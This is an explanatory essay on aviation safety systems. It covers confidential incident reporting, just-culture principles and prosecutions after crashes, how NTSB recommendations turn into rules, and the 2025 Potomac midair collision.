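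The mix of reporters is also uneven. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 53 per cent of ASRS reports and mechanics sent 3 per cent. Mechanics' low share doesn't show that they rarely make mistakes, because they may know less about the scheme or have less reason to fear that the FAA will catch them.

The reports are still useful, because a single one can reveal a hazard such as a pair of mismatched charts.

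### The cost of anonymity

Once ASRS has returned the strip, nobody can ask the reporter another question, which is a problem if the organisation that receives an alert can't find the fault. An airport might want to know which taxiway sign confused a pilot, from which direction and in what light, but if the analyst did not ask, the airport can't get those details from the pilot.

ASRS sent 2,100 alerts between 2007 and 2016, about one for every 330 reports, and got 887 replies. Connell gives a breakdown of them.

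| Reply | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Took action because of the alert | 21% |
| Started to act because of the alert but had not finished | 12% |
| Had already started to act | 15% |
| Disputed the facts | 21% |
| Had too little information to act | 13% |
| Other, such as seeing no problem or still investigating | 18% |

In a third of the replies, the organisation says the alert led to some action. That is about 14 per cent of all alerts sent, though the true figure could be higher because some organisations may have fixed a problem without replying. In another third, the organisation disputes the facts or says the alert contained too little information. Anonymity probably explains some of these replies, though some reporters must have been wrong.

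Organisations replied more often at the start. In its first quarter, ASRS sent 130 alert bulletins and received responses to 108. It sent one bulletin for every 11 reports, so the early alerts may have covered more obvious hazards that had built up over the years.

The FAA and NASA evaluated the alert process in the 1990s and concluded that it needed improvement. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Corrie, 1997) describes the limits set by immunity and confidentiality as the overriding factors in making progress. If ASRS kept reporters' names for longer, it could answer more questions, but a court or the FAA might then try to obtain the names. NASA has chosen to lose some information so that it has no names to hand over.

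### Reporting to the airline, and reporting by law

An airline can follow up on a report more easily than an outside body can, because it knows its own crews, aircraft and routes. Many US airlines run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) under an agreement with the FAA and, usually, the union. A committee with a representative from each party reviews the reports, and it can question the reporter, look at the flight data and arrange more training. The FAA also gives limited immunity to people who report this way.

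The FAA's *ASRS*, a NASA paper from about 2002, lists the weaknesses of reporting schemes run within a company. Staff may hold back when they worry about legal liability, and the company may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad or helps a competitor. Even a company that avoids both problems can fail to inform other airlines, as United did in 1974. Airlines now address this by forwarding reports to ASRS, so the airline can follow up with its own pilot while NASA looks for the same problem elsewhere.

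Europe relies much more on legal duties to report. Britain has required reports of certain events since 1976, the year ASRS opened, and added a separate confidential scheme, CHIRP, in 1982. EU Regulation 376/2014, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report listed types of event within 72 hours. Their employer then has 72 hours to tell the national authority. If the employer finds a safety risk, it must send its first analysis within 30 days of the original report and should normally finish within three months. The regulation also requires voluntary channels for reporting anything not on the list.

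| | ASRS | ASAP | EU Regulation 376/2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must people report? | No | No | Yes, for listed events |
| Who receives the report? | NASA | The airline, with the FAA and usually a union | Usually the employer, then the national authority |
| Deadline | 10 days, to qualify for the waiver | Set by each agreement | 72 hours |
| Can someone question the reporter later? | Only until NASA returns the strip | Yes | Yes, through the employer |

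European reporters are therefore not anonymous to their employer's safety staff, although their names must not be entered in national databases. The regulation protects them from punishment for honest mistakes, but not for wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

Reynard argues that mandatory schemes may collect more reports, but that these can be superficial because people fill in the boxes and worry about who will read them. Volunteers write more because they want someone to solve the problem. Reynard ran a voluntary scheme and had reason to prefer it, but the argument is plausible for mistakes that only the crew knows about. A law can do little to make a pilot admit misreading a chart if nobody else noticed. Mandatory reporting works better for events that leave evidence, such as an engine failure, because an employer that hides one risks being caught. It also brings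 in reports from people who don't need immunity and would otherwise not bother to report.

### Deciding which reports matter

In any reporting scheme, someone has to decide which of thousands of reports deserve attention. Most describe events in which nothing much happened, and ranking them by the worst possible outcome helps little, because almost any mistake in an aircraft could in theory kill everyone on board. Reynard admitted that ASRS staff could not say what a trivial report looked like, because several reports that seemed trivial on their own could together reveal a serious problem.

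Carl Macrae, a British researcher who studies safety in organisations, spent long periods with airline safety investigators to see how they made these choices. In *Close Calls* (2014), he writes that they treat a report mainly as a clue to how well the airline's protections work. They want to know what stopped the event from getting worse and whether they could rely on it next time. They also look for signs that the airline has misunderstood something about its own operation.

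Two crews might each set the wrong altitude without coming near anything. In the first cockpit, the other pilot notices during a routine cross-check and corrects it within seconds. In the second, nobody notices until a controller happens to glance at the screen. An investigator of the kind Macrae describes would worry more about the second case, because the cross-check failed and the controller caught the error only by chance. The first case may even be reassuring, because the cross-check worked.

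These judgements depend on experience and are hard to turn into a score or checklist. Macrae's study shows how skilled investigators think, but it can't show how many crashes their choices prevented or how often they dismissed a report that mattered.

In 1974, United's investigators asked whether other pilots could read the chart correctly, found that they could, and went no further. Macrae's investigators would probably have asked what would protect a crew who misread it. On the October flight, the controller did not stop the descent, and the crew did not notice their mistake until after they landed.

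## When should a person who made a mistake be punished?

Most people would accept United's promise not to punish pilots who reported misreading a chart, but few would extend it to pilots who reported flying drunk. Airlines and regulators try to separate such cases through an approach they call "just culture", in which staff are not punished for honest mistakes but can be for gross negligence or deliberate violations.

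### Where to draw the line

The psychologist James Reason did much to popularise the idea of a just culture. In his foreword to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from the GAIN network of airlines, unions and regulators, he argues that the "no-blame" cultures of the 1990s improved on the punitive ones before them but had two weaknesses. They failed to deal with people who knowingly and repeatedly did dangerous things, and they offered no way to tell culpable acts from innocent ones.

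Reason wanted organisations to first negotiate with their staff where to draw the line between culpable and blameless acts. Once people trust that line, they report their mistakes, and the organisation can learn from the reports. Aviation organisations that had begun this process judged that only about 10 per cent of the actions that contributed to bad events were culpable. If that rough figure is right, staff could report the great majority of unsafe acts without fear of punishment.

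In 2001, David Marx, an American safety consultant, distinguished four kinds of behaviour. Human error is inadvertently doing the wrong thing. Negligence is failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed, and recklessness is seeing the risk and taking it without good reason. The worst is intentional violation, in which a person foresees the result and goes ahead anyway. Marx would discipline people for recklessness but not for ordinary negligence. He later taught a simpler version with three categories: error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness. At-risk behaviour means taking a shortcut without recognising the danger, or believing it is justified, and Marx recommends coaching for it.

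Marx also objected to punishing people according to how badly things turned out. People can control what they intend to do, but not when they will slip or what the slip will lead to. This view conflicts with the ASRS waiver, which does not cover accidents.

The European Union put just culture into law with Regulation 376/2014. Its definition protects people from punishment for actions and decisions that are "commensurate with their experience and training", so a trainee does not have to meet a veteran's standard. It excludes gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. People who disregard an obvious risk lose their protection only if the disregard was "manifest, severe and serious" and they failed profoundly in their professional duty, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness.

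### A vehicle on the runway

Suppose a tower controller lets a maintenance vehicle onto the runway, handles several other calls and forgets about it. Six minutes later, the controller clears an airliner to take off. The pilots see the vehicle and stop in time. The GAIN guide reproduces a decision tree by Reason that the controller's manager could use to decide what to do.

The manager first asks whether the controller meant to cause harm, which would be a matter for the police, and whether the controller had been drinking or taking drugs. In this case, the answer to both questions is no.

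The manager then asks whether the controller knowingly broke a safety procedure. Perhaps the tower's rules require a reminder on the display whenever a vehicle is on the runway, and this controller left it out on purpose. The manager must then find out whether the rule was workable. If the reminder hides part of the display and the whole tower has stopped using it, Reason would call the omission a system-induced violation, and the tower needs a better reminder. If the reminder worked well, the controller may have been reckless.

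If the controller forgot, the manager applies the substitution test by asking other controllers with similar training and experience whether they would have acted differently, given the traffic at the time and what their colleague could see. If they say "probably not", blame is inappropriate. If they say they would have remembered the vehicle, the manager checks whether poor training, poor selection or inexperience explains the difference, and considers negligence only after ruling these out. Finally, the manager looks at the controller's record. Earlier errors may justify more training, but they don't prove guilt, because in some jobs anyone would make frequent mistakes.

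The result of the test should be the same even if the airliner had hit the vehicle and killed its driver. In practice, colleagues who know that someone died may find the mistake harder to excuse. They may also be too lenient, since they could be judged next. And if everyone in the tower has the same bad habit, everyone passes the test. This is less of a defect than it seems, because punishing one controller would not change the others' habit.

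### Does protection produce more reports?

Denmark provides the best-known evidence. In 2000, the chairman of its air traffic controllers' association described on prime-time television what kept controllers from reporting. Parliament took up the issue, and a new law came into force in August 2001, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The law made reporting compulsory and prohibited the authorities from disclosing the reports. Controllers who report an event within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage or substance abuse.

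Danish controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the law and 980 in the first year under it. The two totals are not directly comparable, because all 15 earlier reports concerned losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. GAIN counts 40 to 50 reports of that kind under the new law, about three times as many. Most of the other new reports described kinds of event that controllers had not reported before. Reports from pilots, who already had a voluntary scheme, rose by more than 75 per cent.

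Even the threefold rise probably reflects more reporting, since aircraft are unlikely to have come too close three times as often within a year. But Denmark made reporting a legal duty at the same time, and the air traffic service briefed its controllers, hired investigators and told people who filed reports what it had found. It is therefore unclear from the figures how much of the rise the protection caused, though the controllers' main worries during the briefings were about confidentiality and punishment, which suggests that it mattered. The reports revealed many situations in which an aircraft or vehicle could have strayed onto a runway, and the authorities acted on these.

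In the United States, some pilots stopped taking part in protected reporting because they no longer trusted the protection. Pilots at Delta left ASAP, the scheme for reporting mistakes to the airline, in December 2006, and pilots at American, Comair and US Airways left around 2008. *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, reported that many pilots regarded any corrective action after a report as punishment, including extra simulator training. Pilots and airlines also disagreed about whether an airline could discipline someone if it learned of the event from another source.

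American's withdrawal was the most surprising, because the airline had invented ASAP and run it for 14 years. NBC DFW reported that the pilots' union accused managers of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses, while the company said it preferred to keep the existing terms. An editorial in AeroSafety World (2008) describes years of bad relations over pay cuts and executive bonuses, and reports that ASAP had been part of the bargaining for months. The union may therefore have used the programme partly as leverage. Delta's programme returned in January 2009 at the FAA's urging, and American's in March, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009).

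It is unclear from these accounts how many mistakes went unreported in the meantime, and pilots could still write to NASA. But the dispute shows that a reporting scheme can collapse without any change in its rules if pilots stop trusting managers to follow them.

### The prosecutions after Linate and Gol 1907

Much of this protection ends once people die. The Danish immunity does not cover accidents. Under the EU regulation, governments must not prosecute unintentional violations they learn of only through a report, but national criminal law takes precedence. In countries such as Italy, negligence that kills can be a crime, so a court may convict a controller of manslaughter for what just culture would treat as an honest mistake.

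On 8 October 2001, in thick fog at Milan's Linate airport, a private Cessna took the wrong taxiway, crossed a line of red stop lights and entered the runway, where a Scandinavian Airlines jet hit it. The collision killed 118 people. The airport had no working ground radar, and its signs and markings were substandard. According to a FlightGlobal editorial, the controller had given both aircraft correct clearances but had not challenged the Cessna pilot's vague replies.

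In 2004, a Milan court convicted all four defendants in the main trial. It sentenced the controller to eight years in prison, about twice what the prosecutor had asked for. An appeal court changed most of the outcomes in 2006, as a lawyer for the victims' side recounts in Comitato 8 Ottobre's *Information on the Status of the Ordinary Trial*. Avionews' *Linate massacre, final act* reports that Italy's highest court upheld the appeal court's judgment.

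| Defendant | Sentence in 2004 | After the appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Tower controller | 8 years | 3 years, none of it to be served |
| Airport director | 8 years | Acquitted |
| Civil aviation authority official responsible for Milan's airports | 6½ years | Acquitted |
| Head of the air traffic control company | 6½ years | 6½ years |

The appeal judges called the controller the "last and, therefore, weakest link". They reasoned that the controller's error had lasted a few seconds, while the head of the company had failed for a long time to replace the radar. Their view is close to Reason's, but the courts took two years and an appeal to reach it, and the controller's manslaughter conviction still stood.

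The second case began on 29 September 2006, when an Embraer business jet and a Boeing 737, Gol flight 1907, collided over the Amazon. All 154 people on the Boeing died, while the business jet landed with its seven occupants unhurt. Brazilian controllers had cleared the two aircraft on a collision course. The business jet's transponder, which transmits its altitude to controllers and other aircraft, had stopped working, and this failure disabled the jet's collision warning system. Investigators could not determine why the transponder stopped.

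Brazilian courts disagreed about whether to punish the controller most involved in the 2006 midair collision. A military court gave the controller a suspended 14-month sentence, partly for not noticing that the transponder signal was lost, according to AIN's *Controller sentenced over 2006 Brazil midair* (2010). Seven months later, a federal judge acquitted the same controller on the grounds that the controller was "not qualified ... to even come near a console", and called for a criminal investigation of whoever had approved the controller's appointment. *Brazil judge finds ATCO innocent, slams ATC in Legacy midair* (Trautvetter, 2011) reports that the judge convicted a second controller, who had set up the radio frequencies wrongly and missed twelve calls from the jet.

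The judge also convicted the jet's two American pilots, although the NTSB mostly blamed air traffic control (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Brazil judge convicts 2 U.S. pilots in crash*, 2011). Brazil's Supreme Court upheld their sentences of just over three years. The pilots never served them, and in 2024 a judge closed the case because too much time had passed (Pedicini, *Amazon Legacy 600 Midair Collision Case Closed*, 2024).

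Less than three weeks after the Gol collision, four aviation bodies issued the Flight Safety Foundation's *Joint Resolution Regarding Criminalization of Aviation Accidents*. They wanted prosecutors to act only in cases of sabotage or extreme recklessness, mainly because they thought fear of prosecution silences witnesses. That is plausible, but the resolution lists nine criminal cases without identifying a witness who stayed silent because of one.

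Lawyers also disagree about whether punishing careless people makes others more careful, and the GAIN guide quotes both sides. One side says the threat of punishment gives people another reason to think before they act. The other says negligent people are by definition unaware of the risk, so a threat cannot deter them. A threat might still affect earlier choices, such as whether to come to work exhausted. Pilots already have a strong reason to be careful, because they would die in the crash. Controllers and executives do not share that danger, and an executive who puts off replacing a radar has months to think about that decision. The case for criminal deterrence is therefore stronger for controllers and executives than for pilots.

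### Who decides?

In *Just culture*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2008) argues that the search for a clear line rests on a false assumption, because culpability depends on how people describe an act and is not a fixed property of it. He therefore thinks that who gets to draw the line matters most. The Gol case supports this, because the military court saw a careless professional, while the federal judge saw the same controller as someone the system should never have put in the job.

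Decisions within the industry have the same difficulty. In January 2006, an engine killed a contract mechanic at El Paso while two pilots were running it to help find an oil leak. The pilots reported the accident to their airline's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) within a day, and the program's review committee accepted their report. An FAA inspector complained that the pilots had been reckless, but the committee found no "intentional disregard for safety", a phrase the FAA had never clearly defined. The FAA's representative on the committee had previously flown for the airline. The pilots received warning letters.

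Reason's questions are still useful despite Dekker's argument, because somebody has to decide whether to punish. But his argument means that an organisation should settle in advance who will ask them. GAIN suggests a team drawn from safety, operations, management and personnel staff. The EU regulation requires aviation authorities and the justice system to agree beforehand on how to balance prosecutions against the need for safety information. Such agreements make decisions more predictable, but a prosecutor can still overrule the airline's view of what was an honest mistake.

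Committees inside the industry also leave out the victims. After the first Linate verdicts, Ivana Caffi Motta, whose husband had died in the crash, told reporters that the important thing was that there had been a conviction. "We never had a desire for revenge," she added, according to The Irish Times' *Four officials jailed over Italy's worst air disaster*. In later work, Dekker favours a restorative approach, based on asking who was hurt, what they need and who should provide it. This could give families a full explanation and a say in what changes, but it would not satisfy relatives who want a court to declare publicly that someone did wrong.

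Protections meant to get individuals to speak can also benefit companies. Strict confidentiality rules kept the transport department's auditors from examining the airlines' ASAP records, and the FAA had no national collection of its own. In the summaries the auditors did see, the same problems and proposed remedies appeared quarter after quarter. Confidentiality made it hard for outsiders to tell whether an airline was fixing anything. The 2006 resolution likewise sought restraint in prosecuting executives and regulators as well as pilots and controllers. Executives may also hide what they know if they fear prison, but they have the power to correct a hazard before it kills anyone.

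A law can protect the person who files a report without protecting their employer. The preamble to the EU regulation, for example, calls for penalties against organisations that fail to analyse the reports they receive or to act on the dangers they find.

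## How does a finding become a change, and why does it sometimes not?

Safety boards and ASRS can only ask for changes, and regulators, manufacturers or airlines decide whether each one is worth its cost. They eventually adopt most recommendations, but many take years, and some go through only after another crash.

### From recommendation to action

The NTSB sends each recommendation to the organisation best able to act on it. The recipient must formally reply and explain what it is or isn't doing, as the FAA notes. The NTSB rates the response as acceptable or unacceptable and follows the case until it can close it. This usually takes several years, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

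If the hazard is in one type of aircraft, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or replace something on every aircraft of that type. In 2017 the NTSB urgently asked for a directive on potentially unsafe wiring in a family of Piper turboprops, and the FAA issued one within seven weeks (Roggow, *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, 2025). The FAA can impose a simple ban even faster. In 2018 the NTSB asked it to stop open-door passenger flights that used harnesses people could not quickly release, and the FAA banned them three days later.

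A new rule for the whole industry takes longer. The FAA normally publishes a proposal, considers comments and has to show that the benefits justify the cost. In *Up in the Air*, Featherston, Sterman and colleagues quote Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, who points out that the NTSB doesn't have to justify the cost and can recommend whatever it thinks would help.

Suppose a rule requiring a cockpit alarm would cost airlines $400 million over 20 years, and the FAA values each life saved at $13 million, roughly the figure US regulators use. A crash that kills 64 people counts as a loss of $832 million. If the FAA expects the alarm to prevent one such crash in 20 years, the rule easily passes a cost-benefit test. If it expects the alarm to prevent one in 60 years, the benefit over 20 years is about $277 million, and the rule fails. The result depends on an estimate of how often a very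 rare event will happen, and new rules become harder to justify as crashes become rarer.

Some changes only require new training. In 2016 the NTSB asked the FAA, and three companies that run control towers under contract, to teach controllers about recent midair collisions. The companies did so, but the NTSB judged the FAA's response unacceptable.

Companies can also act without an order. In 2022 a seaplane dived into the water near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people on board, because a missing lock ring had let part of the tail controls unscrew. At the NTSB's request, the manufacturer changed its manual to have mechanics fit a new ring whenever they repair that part. Although this was a simple and inexpensive change, the board didn't close the case until April 2026, more than three years after the crash.

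### How often recommendations succeed

The share of NTSB safety recommendations that are accepted is usually given as about 82 per cent. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives between 80.5 and 82.5 per cent for every year from 1988 to 2008. These figures are so steady that they are probably cumulative rates since the board was founded in 1967, which would hide any recent decline.

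Roggow took all 187 aviation recommendations that the NTSB issued from 2015 to 2019 and looked up their status in January 2025.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, action acceptable | 80 | 43% |
| Closed, action unacceptable | 29 | 16% |
| Closed for other reasons | 9 | 5% |
| Open, response acceptable so far | 55 | 29% |
| Open, response unacceptable | 14 | 7% |

Five to ten years after the NTSB made these recommendations, recipients had carried out fewer than half of them to its satisfaction. Of the 109 that the board had closed with a verdict, 73 per cent were successful. Many of the open recommendations may still succeed, but the hazards remain in the meantime.

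Closed cases often took years too. About a third took 958 days (2.6 years) or less, and another third took more than 1,766 days (4.8 years). Across all kinds of transport, the student reporting project News21 found that the average time to carry out a recommendation rose from a historical 3.4 years to 5.4 years in the 2000s.

The FAA receives most aviation recommendations. Featherston and colleagues found that nearly 25 per cent of those it had received since 2000 ended in unacceptable action or were replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. They also found references to cost-benefit analysis in at least 29 cases when they read the correspondence on responses that the board considered unacceptable.

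One of the longest disputes concerns charter and air taxi flights. In 2016 the NTSB asked the FAA to require that these aircraft carry flight data recorders and that operators monitor the data. At least 19 people, including the basketball player Kobe Bryant, have since died in crashes that led the board to repeat the request. A recorder can prevent a crash only indirectly, by helping an operator notice that its pilots are flying dangerously and correct them in time. That benefit is hard to put into a cost-benefit analysis.

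The FAA is sometimes right to refuse a recommendation. A spokeswoman for its parent department told News21 that the NTSB had once recommended a cockpit warning of runway collisions before the technology existed. The NTSB doesn't have to pay for its proposals or make them work, so it will sometimes ask for too much.

### Warning pilots about the ground

In the early 1970s, crews regularly flew airliners with nothing wrong with them into the ground because they didn't know how low they were. An Alaska Airlines Boeing 727 hit a mountain near Juneau in 1971, killing 111 people, and TWA Flight 514 hit one near Dulles in 1974. By then the engineer Don Bateman had developed a ground proximity warning system. It uses a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing signals off the ground below, and sounds an alarm if that height is falling too fast.

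Within weeks of the TWA crash, the FAA ordered large airliners to carry the system and gave airlines about a year to install it. Fatal crashes of this kind among large passenger aircraft fell from about 3.5 a year to about two a year in the mid-1970s. The system probably caused much of the drop, but these are small numbers. The FAA also clarified the type of clearance that had misled the TWA crew and gave controllers their own alarm for aircraft flying too low.

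The system sensed only the ground directly below the aircraft, so if a steep mountain lay ahead, the alarm sounded very late. On 20 December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, selected the wrong radio beacon in the navigation computer, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains in the dark. The alarm sounded about twelve seconds before impact. The pilots climbed as hard as they could, but they had left the speed brakes extended, and all but four of the people on board died.

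Bateman's team was already working on a better system, which compares the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain and can warn the crew about a mountain up to a minute ahead. After the Cali crash, American Airlines and other large airlines began to install it voluntarily. In 2000 the FAA required it on turbine aircraft with six or more passenger seats, with a deadline of 2005 for existing aircraft. The crash investigators had also asked for charts that showed mountains more clearly, and AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* lists this among the recommendations the board closed years later.

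Very few airliners with the newer system have since flown into high ground. An Airblue Airbus did so near Islamabad in 2010 after its captain ignored repeated warnings, and all 152 people on board died.

Terrain warning was relatively easy to introduce because an airline that installed it made its own aircraft safer immediately, whatever equipment other aircraft carried.

### Keeping aircraft apart

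Collision avoidance took much longer. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and engineers began to look for a device that would warn pilots about other aircraft. They struggled to build one that worked in crowded skies without constant false alarms. The device also had to communicate with equipment on the other aircraft, so the industry needed a common standard before anyone could benefit much.

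In 1978 a Boeing 727 and a small Cessna collided over San Diego, and 144 people died. In 1981 the FAA settled on a design called the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). TCAS sends signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to estimate how soon they will meet. It first gives a traffic advisory, which tells the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

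The FAA still did not require airlines to install TCAS. In August 1986 an Aeroméxico airliner collided with a small private aircraft over Cerritos, near Los Angeles, killing 82 people, some of them in their homes. The following year Congress ordered the FAA to make TCAS compulsory, and large US airliners had to carry it by the end of 1993, 37 years after the Grand Canyon collision.

In 2001, the rules didn't make clear enough what pilots should do if TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, told them to climb and a controller told them to descend. That January, this happened to a Japan Airlines crew, who followed the controller and narrowly missed another of the company's jets. Japanese investigators had not yet published their report when the same conflict arose over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002. A Russian crew followed the controller and descended, while a DHL cargo crew followed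 TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided, killing 71 people. ICAO, the UN aviation agency, then made it clear that pilots should follow TCAS. The near miss had revealed the flaw 17 months before the collision, but investigation and international agreement were too slow to correct it in time.

### Teaching crews to speak up

Some hazards come from how people treat one another. On 28 December 1978, the captain of United Airlines flight 173 delayed landing at Portland, Oregon, to deal with a landing gear problem. The DC-8 circled for about an hour. The other two crew members knew that fuel was running low and mentioned it, but never forcefully enough to make the captain land. The engines ran out of fuel, and the aircraft crashed in a suburb. Ten of the 189 people on board died.

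The NTSB recommended that airlines teach captains to use their crews' knowledge and teach junior crew members to be assertive. NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, and United began a training course soon afterwards. Pilots in this training, now called crew resource management, practise voicing concerns, dividing up tasks and questioning decisions, often in a simulator with a realistic emergency. A first officer learns to state the problem and propose a solution ("We have fifteen minutes of fuel, and I think we should land now") instead of hinting at it. The FAA made the training compulsory for airlines in the 1990s, well over a decade after United started.

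The best-known success also involved a United flight. In 1989 an engine on flight 232 broke apart and disabled the DC-10's flight controls. The crew and an off-duty instructor steered by varying the power of the two remaining engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa. The captain credited the training. Researchers have found that it changes pilots' attitudes and their behaviour in simulators, but crashes are too rare to test directly how many it prevents.

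### Choosing what to fix first

Investigators study one crash at a time, so the latest crash may get the most attention even if another kind of accident kills more people. In 1997, after a series of US crashes, airlines, unions, manufacturers and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to set priorities together. As Higgins recounts in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, the members decided early on that airlines would not compete on safety and would share their data.

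The team sorts past accidents by type, such as loss of control or flight into terrain, and estimates how much each type contributes to the risk of death. It then estimates how much of that risk each remedy would remove and how practical each remedy is. Suppose one type of crash accounts for 30 per cent of the risk, and an alarm would prevent half of those crashes on the 80 per cent of aircraft that will carry it. The alarm would remove 12 per cent of the total risk (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8). A training course that prevents a tenth of the same crashes would remove at most 3 per cent, so the team would choose the alarm unless it cost far more. The first measure the team adopted was the newer terrain-warning system.

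The team aimed to cut the risk of death on US airlines by 80 per cent within ten years, and it later claimed a cut of 83 per cent. But it started after an unusually bad period, so the figures would probably have improved somewhat by chance alone. Barnett's figures also show risk falling worldwide by about 54 per cent every ten years. The team may well have sped up the decline in the United States, but it can't take credit for all of it.

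At first the team mostly studied past crashes. It now also uses data from ordinary flights, since recorders store thousands of measurements on each one. An analyst can see, for example, that crews are approaching a particular runway too fast, long before a plane runs off the end. The FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) system combines such data with pilots' reports from many airlines. Warren Randolph, a senior NTSB official, told an audience in November 2026 that companies needed protection from enforcement before they would share information, according to AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026).

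### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet from Wichita, PSA Airlines flight 5342, was about to land at Washington's Reagan National Airport when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter. All 64 people on the jet and the three soldiers in the helicopter died.

The helicopter was following Route 4, a published path along the Potomac that passed under the approach to runway 33. A helicopter over the eastern bank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a landing jet. The gap was smaller farther from the bank.

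The NTSB's chairwoman gave Congress the board's full analysis, published as Homendy (2026), *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. It describes how one protection after another failed in about two minutes:

- One controller was handling both airliners and helicopters, although enough staff were present to split the job.
- The controller told the helicopter crew that a jet was circling to runway 33, but the word "circling" did not get through. Only 5 to 7 per cent of arrivals from the south used that runway, so the crew probably watched the wrong aircraft.
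- The helicopter's instructor pilot reported seeing the jet and took responsibility for avoiding it.
- The controller later told the crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked the instruction.
- The helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, which was within the permitted tolerances. The crew thought they were below 200 feet, but the aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

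TCAS warned the jet's crew about 20 seconds before the collision, but only with the words "Traffic, traffic". PSA had trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on that warning alone. TCAS gave no order to climb because its designers had suppressed such orders below 900 feet during descent, to avoid false alarms near airports. In NTSB simulations with a newer system, lowering this limit to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90 per cent.

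### Thousands of close encounters

The data showed the danger long before the fatal crash. From October 2021 to December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, according to ABC11's *DC plane crash*. That is about 13 times a day. In 85 of these encounters, they came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

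Most of the 15,214 encounters were probably legal and uneventful. The rules set no minimum distance if a pilot could see the other aircraft and agreed to avoid it. This helps explain why nobody treated the encounters as an emergency, but it also means that safety at the airport often depended on one pilot correctly identifying the other aircraft.

People had also reported the problem, and the failure came after their reports arrived. Airline pilots filed about 18 reports a year of close calls with helicopters near the airport, and controllers told investigators that they felt comfortable using their own confidential reporting scheme.

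| Who | What they knew or could have found out | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tower controllers | They had marked the site of the future collision as a hotspot | They could propose changes to the route but not make them |
| FAA air traffic managers | They had access to nearly all the data | Reviewers looked mainly for broken rules and missed the pattern |
| PSA Airlines | It saw its pilots' reports and some TCAS warnings | It had no access to the counts of close encounters |
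| The Army | It could have asked for FAA data and monitored its own flights | It did neither, and its local brigade had no reports of near collisions |

FAA software flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. ASIAS, the pooled system, had some of the relevant data, but its staff did not actively monitor that data. On the northern section of Route 4, 260 of 523 helicopter flights had exceeded the maximum altitude at some point. The Army could have noticed this from its own helicopters' recorders, but had no programme to analyse their data.

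Helicopter operators often didn't know about the close calls, because when a helicopter without TCAS sets off an alarm in an airliner, only the airliner's crew hears it. One operator changed its procedures after learning that its helicopters had been setting off alarms.

### The proposals to move the route

In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. A working group of tower controllers then proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled that senior managers did not explain why it was not adopted. The group also asked the FAA to mark hotspots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term only for hazards on the ground.

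The FAA was supposed to review helicopter routes every year but could not produce any record of doing so for Washington. In 2023 the regional control centre asked to reduce arrivals per hour, but a manager there told investigators that the request did not go to higher levels because it was "too political".

The FAA also declined to require better warning equipment. Aircraft in busy airspace must broadcast their position (ADS-B Out). An ADS-B In receiver can show pilots nearby traffic and describe its position. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA told the NTSB that it would not add to its ADS-B requirements. That exchange was about small commercial operators, so a different answer would not necessarily have put a receiver in the PSA jet. The NTSB estimates that a receiver would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision.

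In January 2026 the NTSB found that the probable cause included the placement of the route and the FAA's failures to review it and to act on recommendations. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* also lists the helicopter crew's failure to avoid the jet, the controllers' workload and the Army's failure to warn its pilots about altimeter errors. The authorities had had a chance to act before the collision, as they had before the second Boeing 737 MAX crash in 2019. Homendy adds that some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist would speak to investigators only after retiring.

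### What changed afterwards

On 11 March 2025, the NTSB called the risk "intolerable" and urgently recommended closing that section of Route 4 whenever runway 33 was in use for landings. The FAA (2025) announced a permanent closure three days later, less than seven weeks after the collision and about twelve years after controllers first proposed it. The change had been practical all along, but before the crash no senior manager had a strong enough reason to make it.

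The NTSB's other remedies are moving more slowly. The board made 50 recommendations in 2026, 33 of them to the FAA. According to The Air Current, the FAA promised an update on all 33 by 31 May 2027, and any change in the number of arrivals will wait for an analysis that year.

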